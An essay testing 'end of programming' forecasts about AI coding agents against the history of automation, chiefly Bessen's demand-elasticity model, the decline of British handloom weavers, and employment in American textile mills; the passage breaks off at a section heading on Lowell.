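# Past automation of weaving, programming and typing as a test of the "end of programming" prediction

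## The prediction that programming will end, and how history can test it

Programming has been a paid trade since the 1950s, and for nearly as long people have predicted that some new tool would remove the need for skilled programmers. Enthusiasts made this end-of-programming prediction about English-like business languages around 1960 and about report generators in the 1980s, and they now make it about AI systems that write code.

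The computer scientist Matt Welsh stated the current form of the prediction bluntly in early 2023, in *The End of Programming*, an essay for the magazine Communications of the ACM. He forecast that trained AI models would replace most software outright, so that people would show a machine examples instead of writing rules for it. He also forecast that AI would write any ordinary programs still needed, with humans "relegated to, at best, a supervisory role". Welsh set no deadline, but he wrote that it would be amazing if universities still taught computer science in the present way in 30 years, "or even 10 years". The tools of 2025 and 2026 have come closer to the second forecast than the first, because coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input) mostly produce code in the same languages that people used before.

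Later forecasters have been more willing to give dates. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company that sells the coding agent Claude Code, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. At a World Economic Forum session in January 2026, he went further, saying that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from end to end. Munis's *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in February 2026 that by the end of the year everyone would code and the title of software engineer would start to go away. Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026)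 reports that in June the chief executive of the business-software company SAP said people might stop developing software there within a few years. Amodei and Cherny have a product to sell, but they also see new models before almost anyone else does.

### Four versions of the prediction

These people are not all forecasting the same thing. The prediction has four versions, and they can come true separately:

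- **Hand-coding:** people stop writing code by hand.
- **Employment:** fewer people have jobs making software.
- **Pay:** the people who make software earn less.
- **Amateurs:** people without training make the software that professionals used to make.

Amodei's forecast of March 2025 is an example of the hand-coding version. In the same answer, Amodei said a programmer would still have to specify what the program is for, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it is secure. Amodei expected human productivity to rise as long as such tasks remained, and AI to take over these "little islands" later, at no stated date. The SAP forecast is about employment. Cherny's forecast is mainly about amateurs, though Cherny's own work is also an example of the hand-coding version. Cherny has not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025 but still checks what the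 agent produces.

Pay needs to be measured separately from employment because a trade could gain workers while their wages fall. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites a finding by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that when a tool automates the expert tasks in an occupation, more people can enter it and wages fall. Automating the inexpert tasks has the opposite effect.

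A single episode can confirm one version of the prediction and refute another. Compilers, for example, translate high-level languages, written in words or formulas, into the machine's own instructions. Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, points out that once compilers had spread, most programmers stopped writing assembly code, the low-level notation of the time, yet the number of programmers grew. Someone who had predicted the end of hand-written assembly code would have been right, but wrong to predict fewer jobs as a result. O'Reilly makes the same argument about Windows, the web and cloud computing, and concludes that AI will end programming only "as we know it today".

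Job counts can support either side of the argument, depending on which occupations are included. US statisticians separate programmers, who write code to someone else's design, from software developers, who also decide what to build and design it. A blog post, *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), compares the two series. In 2000 each occupation had about 700,000 workers. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million software developers. The number of programmers had fallen by two-fifths, but the combined total had grown by half. Employers may have moved some people from one title to the other without changing their work, which would explain part of the shift between occupations but hardly the growth in the total. Much of the disagreement over history arises in a similar way, because one side cites the work that disappeared and the other cites the people who stayed.

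### Tasks, occupations and the people in them

A task is one piece of work, such as typing a letter or writing a function. An occupation is a job made up of many tasks. Partial automation takes over some of an occupation's tasks, and complete automation takes over all of them.

Complete automation of an occupation has been very rare. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen, the source of much of the theory that both sides use, followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census forward to 2010. He found only one, the elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Among the others that disappeared, boardinghouse keepers lost their customers, and telegraph operators lost theirs to newer technology, which Bessen does not count as automation. The test is lenient because an occupation passes if it survives "in some form", even if it has lost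 nine-tenths of its workers. The count also does not cover the effects of tools invented after 2010.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software engineering as a sandwich of three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, while the outer two resist automation in ways that better models alone will not overcome. Amodei described the job in much the same way in early 2025 but expects the outer layers to be automated too. The two sides therefore disagree less about what AI does to coding than about whether deciding and delivering will stay human work.

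The split also limits how much a fast tool can speed up a job. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends 40 hours out of every 100 writing code. A tool that doubles coding speed cuts the whole job to 80 hours, so labour productivity (output per hour of human work) rises by 25 per cent. A tool that makes coding instantaneous cuts the job to 60 hours, and productivity rises by 67 per cent. Both calculations assume that the other tasks take as long as before, which may not be true. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but that the gain did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which colleagues check new code. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

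When a trade shrinks, employers can dismiss the people already working in it, or keep them and stop hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) cites research that found both patterns in modern industry: automation in the Netherlands displaced workers already in their jobs, while industrial robots in Germany hurt young people entering the labour market. The paper's own study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, fits the German pattern, with less hiring into junior coding jobs and no rise in departures. Total employment over a year or two can fail to show such a change, because a firm hires few people each year compared with its existing staff.

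### When productivity raises employment

If a tool lets one person do the work of two, half the jobs disappear only if customers buy the same amount as before. Bessen's model shows in three steps what happens when the amount they buy changes.

Let L be the labour an industry employs, in hours, and A its labour productivity. Output q is then

q = A · L

Let w be the hourly wage. An hour of work costs w and yields A units, so the labour in one unit costs w/A. If producers compete, none can charge much more than cost for long, and the price p settles at

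p = w / A

Finally, let D(p) be the quantity customers buy at price p. Producers make what they can sell, so D(p) = A · L, which gives

L = D(p) / A

A rise in productivity has two effects in this last formula. It increases the divisor A, which cuts employment, and it lowers the price, which raises D(p). Which effect is stronger depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the wage stays the same, a one per cent rise in A lowers the price by one per cent and raises sales by ε per cent, while each unit needs one per cent less labour. Employment therefore changes by ε − 1 per cent. It rises if ε is above 1, falls if ε is below 1, and does not change if ε is exactly 1.

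The same tool, with the same gain in productivity, can raise employment in one trade and reduce it in another, depending on the elasticity of demand. Suppose productivity doubles and the price halves. If the elasticity is 1.5 throughout, sales rise by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.83. Each unit takes half the labour, so employment rises to 1.41 times its old level. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their old level, and employment falls to 0.71 times its old level.

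We can see this without elasticities. Since 1/A equals p/w, employment also equals total spending on the product divided by the wage. So a cheaper product supports more jobs only if customers spend more on it in total.

Bessen concludes from the rule that faster technical change does not in itself threaten employment. It speeds up job growth when elasticity is above 1 and job losses when elasticity is below 1.

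O'Reilly's case for optimism about programmers is that if AI makes them ten times as productive and the opportunities for useful software multiply by twenty, the world will need twice as many programmers. If price falls in step with productivity, those figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 1.3. If opportunities multiplied by five instead, the world would need half as many programmers. The example shows that optimism depends on opportunities growing faster than productivity, but O'Reilly assumes the twentyfold growth and does not measure it.

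The elasticity of demand can also change over time. Bessen's explanation comes from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit. When stone is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most. As it gets cheaper, they put it to new uses, such as paving roads. Elasticity is high while most possible uses are still too expensive, because each fall in price makes many more affordable, and it drops once customers have nearly all they want. An industry can therefore add workers for decades as it mechanises, then shed them as mechanisation continues. Bessen's estimates for cotton, steel and cars follow this pattern.

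### The Jevons effect and the limits of the rule

The Jevons effect is the rebound in use that follows a fall in cost. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, summarises his point that better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made coal power cheaper and so more widely used. Many people who doubt that programming will end now apply the effect to software. But employment can fall despite the rebound, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, where sales rise by 41 per cent. For employment to grow, sales must rise by a larger proportion than the price falls. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the idea to software production and leaves open the empirical question of whether the rebound is that large.

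*We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), a blog post, assumes that agents will take over the whole process of making software and that developers will survive because there is no limit to how much software people need. It concedes that a reader who rejects the second assumption will probably think the profession doomed. As evidence, it cites the bad software on dentists' websites and in government departments, and small businesses that run on a spreadsheet and a group chat. These are good examples of unmet need, but unlimited demand is not enough to show that developers will survive. At a constant price elasticity of 0.5, demand grows without limit as the price falls towards zero, yet employment shrinks throughout.

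The rule also rests on assumptions, and three of them matter for the history of automation.

Higher demand for a product creates jobs only if making it still requires people, so Bessen's framework excludes complete automation. Steele and Cruz attach the same condition to the Jevons effect, which they say extends to jobs only where customers respond to price and the work still requires human skill alongside the tool. Bessen trusted the framework only for the ten or twenty years after 2019, partly because AI might completely replace many more occupations by the end of that period.

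The savings must also reach buyers. If a firm without competitors doubles its productivity and keeps its price, it sells no more than before and needs half the labour, even if customers would have bought much more at a lower price. The formula p = w/A also includes only wages, and the cost of a loom or a subscription to an AI service offsets part of the saving.

The new work must also go to specialists. With self-service, a tool lets customers do a task that a specialist used to do for them, so use of the product may grow greatly without creating any work for specialists. O'Reilly mentions WordPress, which let people who could not program make their own websites. Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, goes further, because the user describes the wanted program in plain English and pays no attention to the code. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in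 Communications of the ACM, quotes a product manager who calls it a way "from zero to one" for people who cannot code. Cherny's own comparison is with scribes and the printing press. Far more people learned to read and write after the press arrived, but very little of the additional writing was work for scribes.

The rule holds the wage fixed, so it cannot predict changes in pay. It also does not predict whether the workers in an expanded trade are the same people as before.

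### Questions for each case

The history of automation can test the prediction only if we ask the same questions about each past tool, whichever side likes to cite it. How far the answers apply to AI is a separate argument.

- What did the tool automate? The answer should name tasks, and say whether any were left for people.
- What did its makers and admirers promise, and by when? A promise of easier programming is different from a promise of no programmers.
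- What happened to employment, both in the occupation that the tool affected and among everyone who made the same product?
- What happened to pay?
- Could newcomers still get in, and did they need the old training?
- What became of the incumbents? A trade may double in size while the people who learned it the old way never work in it again.

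## Handloom weavers and the power loom in Britain, 1780–1850

Britain's handloom weavers are the best-known case of a trade destroyed by a machine. They became desperately poor, and power looms eventually replaced them, but the power loom is unlikely to have been the main cause of their falling pay. Most of the fall came before 1820, when Britain still had few power looms. This contradicts the usual account, given in the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), that the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and weavers' wages collapsed as a result.

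### Cheap yarn and the boom in handweaving

Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers interlace the yarn into cloth. The lengthwise threads on a loom are called the warp, and the crosswise thread is called the weft. A handloom weaver pressed treadles to raise some of the warp threads, sent the weft through the gap with a shuttle, and beat it into place. Each pass of the weft is called a pick. Most weavers worked at home on yarn that a manufacturer supplied, and were paid for each piece of cloth.

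Machines changed spinning before weaving. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule in 1780, and 300 with the machines of about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so automating spinning created a great deal of work for weavers. The number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and many of them were former spinners.

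For some weavers these years were a golden age. The economist Sydney Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, cites witnesses who remembered muslin weavers of the 1790s wearing top boots and ruffled shirts when they brought in their work. The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that weavers earned about as much as building labourers around 1770, and two or three times as much at the height of the boom. Chapman ends the golden age around 1800 and Allen in 1814. Many weavers of coarse cloth did not share in it. In 1793 an Oldham diarist wrote that weavers of fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, could hardly earn "the common necessaries of life".

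### How the power loom worked, and why it spread slowly

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, proposed in 1784 that someone should mechanise weaving as others had mechanised spinning. His first loom needed two men to work it. According to Allen, he spent about £30,000 on later versions without making a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport did better with a design he patented in 1803, in which a crank drove the moving parts.

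The power loom raised the warp threads, threw the shuttle and beat in the weft. A worker still had to mend broken threads and put fresh yarn in the shuttle. On early machines the worker also had to stop the loom often to dress the warp, coating the threads with flour paste to strengthen them.

Horrocks's loom was slower than a good hand weaver. Allen estimates that a good hand weaver made 100 picks a minute while weaving, or 65 on average including time for setting up and repairs. Horrocks's loom averaged 35. It could compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than hand weavers. It also depended on Thomas Johnson's dressing machine, which pasted the warp before it went on the loom and so allowed one worker to mind two looms. Together the two looms averaged 70 picks a minute, slightly more than the hand weaver's 65.

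Allen argues that the weavers' high pay made this crude machine worth building. He modelled the profits of a 100-loom mill at 1800–1814 prices. With dressing machines, a loom needed to average only 38 picks a minute to earn investors 15 per cent a year. If hand weavers had earned no more than building labourers, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute. Inventors did not reach that speed until around 1820, and Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for the extra development. He checks his argument against linen weaving in Ulster. Cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet manufacturers there still used handlooms in the 1840s, when a weaver cost a shilling a day. They turned to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had raised wages.

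Cheap labour later protected the handloom for the same reason. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* cites an official investigator of the 1830s who found that in many fabrics only "the exceedingly low rate of wages" kept handlooms in use. Early power looms also had faults. Chapman notes that they kept running after a thread had broken. In 1819 Kennedy, a writer on the trade, still doubted whether the labour saved was worth the cost of the machinery and power. Fine cloth was even harder to weave by machine. In 1834 the town of Bolton had 7,000 to 8,000 handloom weavers and only 733 people working power looms.

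Cunningham reports that even in 1840 it seemed doubtful that machines would ever weave fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion. By then the average power loom speed in Allen's figures was about 100 picks a minute, and it doubled again by 1860.

### Jobs in weaving to 1850 and after

The standard employment figures come from the statistician George Henry Wood, who published them in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce them and also give the loom counts, taken from official reports of the time.

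| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weaving workers | All cotton factory workers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 90,000 | – |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 187,000 | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 208,000 | at least 100,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | – | 259,000 | – |
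| 1847 | 53,000 | – | 277,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 | – |

Wood's figures are estimates, and the constant 240,000 for 1820 to 1831 is clearly rounded. Another estimate from the period puts the number of handloom weavers at 250,000 as late as 1834, so the decline may have begun a little later than in Wood's figures. Either way, handweaving did not shrink until more than forty years after Cartwright began work on the power loom, and it lost about four-fifths of its workers between 1833 and 1850.

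Power looms and handloom weaving expanded together for a while. Total employment in weaving, by hand and in factories, rose from 251,000 in 1820 to 288,000 in 1833 because demand for cloth grew faster than output per weaver. Employment in the whole cotton industry, including spinning, rose from 366,000 in 1820 to 421,000 in 1833, fell to 330,000 in 1847 and recovered to 371,000 in 1850. Between 1820 and 1850, the industry lost 200,000 handweaving jobs and gained about as many in factories.

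Acemoglu and Johnson write that power-loom weaving never employed "anywhere near as many workers" as handweaving did at its peak. Wood's data support them up to 1833, the last year for which he separates factory weavers from factory spinners. To match handweaving's peak of 240,000 workers, factory weaving would have needed 73 per cent of all cotton factory jobs in 1850, which is hard to believe when its share in 1833 was 36 per cent. By 1862 it would have needed only 53 per cent. Chapman counts about 616,000 power looms in 1890, which would have occupied 308,000 people at two looms per worker, a common arrangement in the 1830s, or 154,000 at four. The claim is therefore safe for the period in which handweaving died out, but Wood's data cannot support the word "never". The claim also applies only to Britain, since factory weaving jobs in the United States grew for much of the century.

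### What cut the weavers' pay

By Wood's figures, handloom weavers earned an average of 240 old pence (£1, or 20 shillings) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers, most of them in spinning, earned about 120 pence throughout. Weavers earned twice as much as factory workers in 1806 but about a fifth less by 1820.

Prices changed too, but weavers' earnings fell just as severely when measured by the food they could buy. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's weekly earnings would buy if divided equally among flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Chapman's version of its table gives 281 pounds in 1797–1804, 131 pounds in 1811–18 and 83 pounds in 1825–32.

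About 85 per cent of the fall in hand weavers' money pay between 1806 and 1830 came before 1820. In 1820 Britain had one power loom for every 17 hand weavers. Even if each power loom produced twice as much cloth as a hand weaver, together they would have done the work of about 28,000 people, or roughly a tenth of the total. It is hard to see how that could have more than halved hand weavers' pay.

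Piece rates were also falling before the power loom came into wide use. Chapman gives the price for weaving one length of cambric, a fine cloth, as 31½ shillings in 1800, 22 in 1810, when the power loom was barely in use, and 12 in 1820. Weavers and their supporters unsuccessfully asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808, and 10,000 weavers took part in a strike in 1813. Cunningham says that their distress at that date cannot be attributed to machinery.

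Easy entry explains much of the early fall in weavers' pay. High pay attracted newcomers, and Cunningham prints an account of how spinning masters with surplus yarn found labourers who were used to lower wages and would weave for less. It was also easy to become an employer. According to a witness Chapman quotes, a man needed only a winding machine, a warping mill and some yarn on credit. These small masters had to sell their cloth every week to keep going, so they took almost any price. As rates fell, weavers worked longer hours to make up the lost income, which put still more cloth on the market.

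The Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family that could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 could earn only 27 in 1816. This fall was too sudden for machinery to have caused it, and it fits a collapse in trade. But peace does not explain why weavers suffered so much more than other people, or why their pay never recovered. Prices in general fell after the wars, yet factory pay hardly changed.

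Acemoglu and Johnson partly blame politics for the fall in weavers' pay. Few working men could vote, and the law forbade workers to bargain together. These restrictions must have weakened the weavers, but the same law applied to factory workers, whose pay held up.

Easy entry also explains only part of the fall in pay, because it should pull pay down only to what newcomers could earn elsewhere. Weavers' pay fell well below that. By mid-century, on Allen's figures, a Lancashire building labourer earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver. The power loom helps explain this further fall. The number of power looms rose sevenfold between 1820 and 1833. Imports of raw cotton grew by 85 per cent between 1821 and 1831, which might have raised weavers' pay in earlier decades, but their pay fell by another quarter. Weavers in some places felt the competition a little sooner, as in Oldham from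 about 1818. Most likely, overcrowding began the fall, the post-war slump deepened it, and the power loom prevented any recovery.

### How skilled the work was

Acemoglu and Johnson describe the people the power loom displaced as "skilled and well-compensated artisan weavers", but later in the same paper they say that weaving was easily learned and generally needed little skill. Each description fits some weavers. Chapman writes that coarse weaving required no special skill and "could be easily and rapidly learnt", and that people who failed at finer work turned to it.

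The official commission that began work in 1839 divided weaving into work that needed neither strength nor skill, work that needed one of the two, and work that needed both or unusual skill. Weavers in the most demanding work still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst-paid in the trade sometimes got five or six. Plain weaving was easy to enter and was also the first kind power looms could do, so the least skilled weavers competed with both new entrants and machines. The collapse of their pay is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a trade that takes years to learn.

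### Why weavers stayed, and who got the factory jobs

Handloom weaving gained 56,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, even as pay collapsed. This was partly because Britain's population was growing very fast and children could learn the trade at the family loom for free. There was also little other work. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that Lancashire had no other booming industry, that machines already did most of the spinning, and that factories did not expand quickly until the 1820s. Some weavers were too poor to switch. Chapman mentions people who could not spare a few days to learn a different kind of work, or find the 20 shillings it cost to refit their looms.

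Many weavers also hated the idea of the factory. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), stresses that people who moved into the mill lost control of their hours, work alongside their families, and the standing of someone who was nobody's servant. He reprints an 1818 address by a Manchester cotton spinner, who describes people working from five in the morning until eight or nine at night, with one break of three-quarters of an hour, in hot rooms behind locked doors. Anyone a few minutes late lost a quarter of a day's pay. The large employers had agreed not to hire a worker whose last master had not discharged him, so he could not easily leave for better wages. The spinner was a party to a strike, but Thompson is interested in which grievances he chose, many of which had little to do with the cost of living.

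It is unclear how much this preference for independence mattered. It cannot have been the whole reason, because in 1820 the factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs, while there were 240,000 hand weavers.

Most of those jobs went to other people. The first power-loom weavers in England and Scotland were nearly all women, with children to help them, and in 1824 the only men employed were usually the dressers. Chapman thinks this was partly because male hand weavers would not move to the power looms. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* says employers also expected women and children to accept lower wages and to be easier to control. Cottage weavers suffered, but men who already wove on handlooms inside factories fared better. Cunningham finds that their employers apparently moved them to other work as power looms came in.

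The trade eventually shrank mainly because young weavers left it. W. E. Hickson, an investigator who reported in 1840, believed that young men were either earning better wages or leaving. He pitied the old weavers, who had waited for better times until they had "failing sight, and failing limbs". According to the Open University account, Thompson believed that many weavers died early from poverty. Other historians dispute this, and few have searched the records to test it.

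### Machine-breaking

Weavers are often confused with the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1813. Thompson describes Luddism as the work of skilled men in small workshops. In the Midlands they were framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked frames that the trade had used for two centuries. They broke the frames of masters who cut rates or made shoddy goods, and often left other frames alone. But in Yorkshire, croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, attacked new machines that did their work. Lancashire crowds attacked a few power-loom mills in 1812.

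The major attack on power looms came in April 1826, during a slump. Many weavers had no work, and those who did earned five to eight shillings a week. Over four days, crowds in east Lancashire tried to destroy every power loom in the district. According to the Open University account, they did not intend to harm people or other property, and hoped to make the government notice that they were starving.

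### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first thought that machinery was good for workers, but Acemoglu and Johnson trace how his view changed. He gave no warning about machines in the first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, published in 1817. That May he rejected the writer John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labour. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition and announced that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change".

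In the chapter, Ricardo imagines a capitalist who produces food and other necessities, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000. The capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce £7,500 worth of goods. He still takes his £2,000, but only £5,500 remains for wages, so he must dismiss more than half his workers. If the machine then yields him the same £2,000 a year, he has lost nothing, although the country produces fewer goods and employs fewer people.

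Wages fall in this example because the capitalist pays for the machine out of the wage fund. If he paid for it out of new savings, they would not have to fall. Ricardo did not want to discourage machines, and some historians read him as expecting higher productivity to raise saving and, in time, the demand for labour. But he no longer thought that a gain for the employer had to be a gain for the worker. In a letter of June 1821 he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour.

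Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a machine can raise average output per worker while lowering the marginal product of labour, which is the output one more worker would add. Employers' willingness to hire depends on the marginal product. They see this as a warning about AI.

They also think that the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He entered Parliament in 1819, sat on a committee on poor relief, and heard of the weavers' protests at a time when power looms were multiplying. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial, and they admit that nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind. The example in his chapter on the subject is not about weaving, and it resembles the argument that Barton had put to him in 1817. If the weavers did persuade him, most of their losses at that time still had causes other than the power loom.

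### Wages in the rest of the economy

A machine that ruins one trade may still help other workers by making goods cheaper and creating demand elsewhere. Whether this happened soon enough to help anyone of the weavers' generation depends on when real wages (wages adjusted for prices) began to rise across Britain.

Economic historians have argued over this for a century, often because they calculate averages differently. In the 1920s John Clapham calculated a national farm wage by averaging the counties as if each had the same number of workers. J. L. Hammond replied that 60 per cent of labourers lived in counties where pay was below that average, and Clapham accepted the correction. Thompson notes that the choice of dates can also determine the answer, since 1780 to 1830 favours the pessimists and 1800 to 1850 the optimists.

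The present dispute over real wages is mostly about which price indices to use and which wages to count. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer the series of Robert Allen and Charles Feinstein, in which real wages did not clearly rise above their earlier trend until well into the 1830s. Gregory Clark's figures show a rise from the 1810s. Estimates of the total gain from 1770 to 1833 range from 8 to 40 per cent, and even the highest is only about half a per cent a year. There was no mass unemployment, and other industries took on workers, but until the 1830s employers did not have to pay them much more.

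Averages also hide how far the earnings of different groups diverged. Allen finds that in Lancashire, building labourers' real earnings rose steadily, farm labourers' hardly changed, and hand weavers' collapsed. Thompson saw no contradiction in holding that average living standards improved slightly between 1790 and 1840 while people worked under harsher control and with less security.

Cotton workers did eventually gain. *Wages in the Cotton Trade* (1910), the Spectator's review of Wood's book, reports his finding that from 1850 wages rose by a greater proportion in no other industry. By 1850 only 40,000 handloom weavers were left, and a weaver who had started at 20 in 1806 was 64.

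## Weavers in American and Japanese mills

American manufacturers began using the power loom in 1814, and it created factory jobs for generations before further automation helped to eliminate them. Bessen calculates that output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If American mills had made all the cotton cloth consumed at the start and end of the century, they would have needed a little over three times as many hours of work at the end.

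This growth is consistent with the collapse of handweaving in Britain, because Bessen counts only mill workers, not handweavers. British cotton factories also gained workers during that collapse. The American figures help show how long an industry can keep adding jobs as it automates, and why it eventually stops.

### Bessen's model of demand

Bessen applies Dupuit's reasoning about stone to cloth. A person buys cloth for every use worth more to them than its price. A first set of clothes is worth almost any price, while curtains are worth having only if cloth is cheap.

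Let f(v) be the amount of cloth needed for uses worth v a yard, scaled so that all possible uses add up to 1. Let F(p) be the share of that cloth whose uses are worth less than the price p. The quantity people buy is then

D(p) = 1 − F(p)

and the price elasticity of demand is

ε = p · f(p) / (1 − F(p))

Here f(p) measures the uses that a small price cut makes affordable, and 1 − F(p) measures the uses that buyers can already afford. As the price falls, 1 − F(p) grows, which tends to lower the elasticity.

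In an invented example, uses for cloth are spread evenly between 0 and 100 cents a yard and the wage stays the same. Employment then rises and falls with total spending on cloth (price times quantity).

| Price per yard | Share of uses affordable | Elasticity | Employment (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 10% | 9.0 | 36 |
| 70 cents | 30% | 2.3 | 84 |
| 50 cents | 50% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 30 cents | 70% | 0.4 | 84 |
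| 10 cents | 90% | 0.1 | 36 |

Employment nearly triples as the price of cloth falls from 90 cents to 50. At 10 cents, employment is back to its starting level, although people buy nine times as much cloth. Economists call this rise and fall an inverted U.

Bessen proves that elasticity drops from above 1 to below 1 as the price falls if the values of the uses follow any of several common distributions, including the even spread in the table and the normal distribution. Employment follows the full inverted U only if the price starts high enough. In the example, if the price starts at 40 cents, employment only falls as cloth gets cheaper. Some distributions do not produce the pattern, such as the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very valuable uses and gives the same elasticity at every price.

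The model is an alternative to two older explanations for the decline of factory jobs. One is that manufacturing loses workers because its productivity grows faster than productivity elsewhere. But in the nineteenth century, productivity grew faster in American cotton mills than on grain farms, and the mills, not the farms, increased their share of the workforce. The other is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities such as clothing as they get richer. Bessen objects that demand for cotton cloth soared as nineteenth-century incomes rose, so people must have treated it as a luxury. He also thinks price mattered more than income. Between 1810 and 2011, American output per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold.

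### How the elasticity of cotton changed

In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen assembled up to two hundred years of data on employment, productivity and consumption per head in American cotton, steel and car manufacturing. To estimate elasticities, he assumed that the values of the uses follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, and fitted it to the data on consumption per head. The estimated elasticity for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995.

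If wages had stayed constant, a 1 per cent rise in productivity would therefore have raised employment by about 1.1 per cent in 1810 and cut it by almost 1 per cent in 1995. If productivity had doubled at the 1995 elasticity, sales would have risen by little more than 1 per cent and nearly half the jobs would have disappeared. Bessen finds the same pattern in steel, where elasticity fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and in cars, where it fell from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007.

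Bessen calls these estimates "very rough". His model is deliberately simple and leaves out the business cycle, competition from close substitutes, and new products that change what people want. The figure for 1810 also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because it comes from the very beginning of the data. The model accounts for at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption per head, but many other smooth curves would probably fit almost as well, because prices mostly fell and consumption mostly rose for two centuries. The broad change from elastic to inelastic demand is more believable than either estimate. Employment figures alone could not establish even that change, because a growing population buys more cloth at any price. Bessen therefore fits demand per head first, then adds population, imports, productivity and working hours to predict employment.

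The American industry that wove broad cloth from cotton and man-made fibres employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, a fall of about 95 per cent. Imports caused some of the losses, especially after 1995, when employment fell below the model's predictions, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Employment in cotton had risen along with productivity during the nineteenth century, but this pattern did not continue through the twentieth.

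### What a factory weaver had to learn

The first power looms often stopped. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008) reconstructs the work from weaving manuals, patents, mill records and timings of some tasks on working looms in museums. A loom of the 1830s made about 130 picks a minute, so its shuttle ran out of yarn roughly every seven and a half minutes. A warp thread broke about every three-quarters of an hour and took a minute to mend. The worst accident was a "smash", in which the loom struck a shuttle stuck in the cloth and could break hundreds of threads, which took about 50 minutes to repair.

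A weaver's output therefore depended on how much of the time she kept the looms running. A loom that could weave four yards an hour produced three if it ran 75 per cent of the time. Beginners sometimes managed only 20 per cent, because they worked slowly, caused faults, and noticed problems too late.

Minding several looms was harder than minding one because the weaver had to anticipate stoppages and decide which loom to deal with next, a skill handloom weavers had never needed. With three looms, a shuttle ran out every two and a half minutes on average, and one loom might stop while she attended to another.

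By 1902 an American weaver tended seven or eight looms and produced over 25 times as many yards of coarse cloth an hour as a handloom weaver a century earlier, so each yard took at least 96 per cent less labour. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, puts the reduction at 98 per cent and argues that the remaining skills became more valuable as machines took over other tasks.

### The third loom at Lowell

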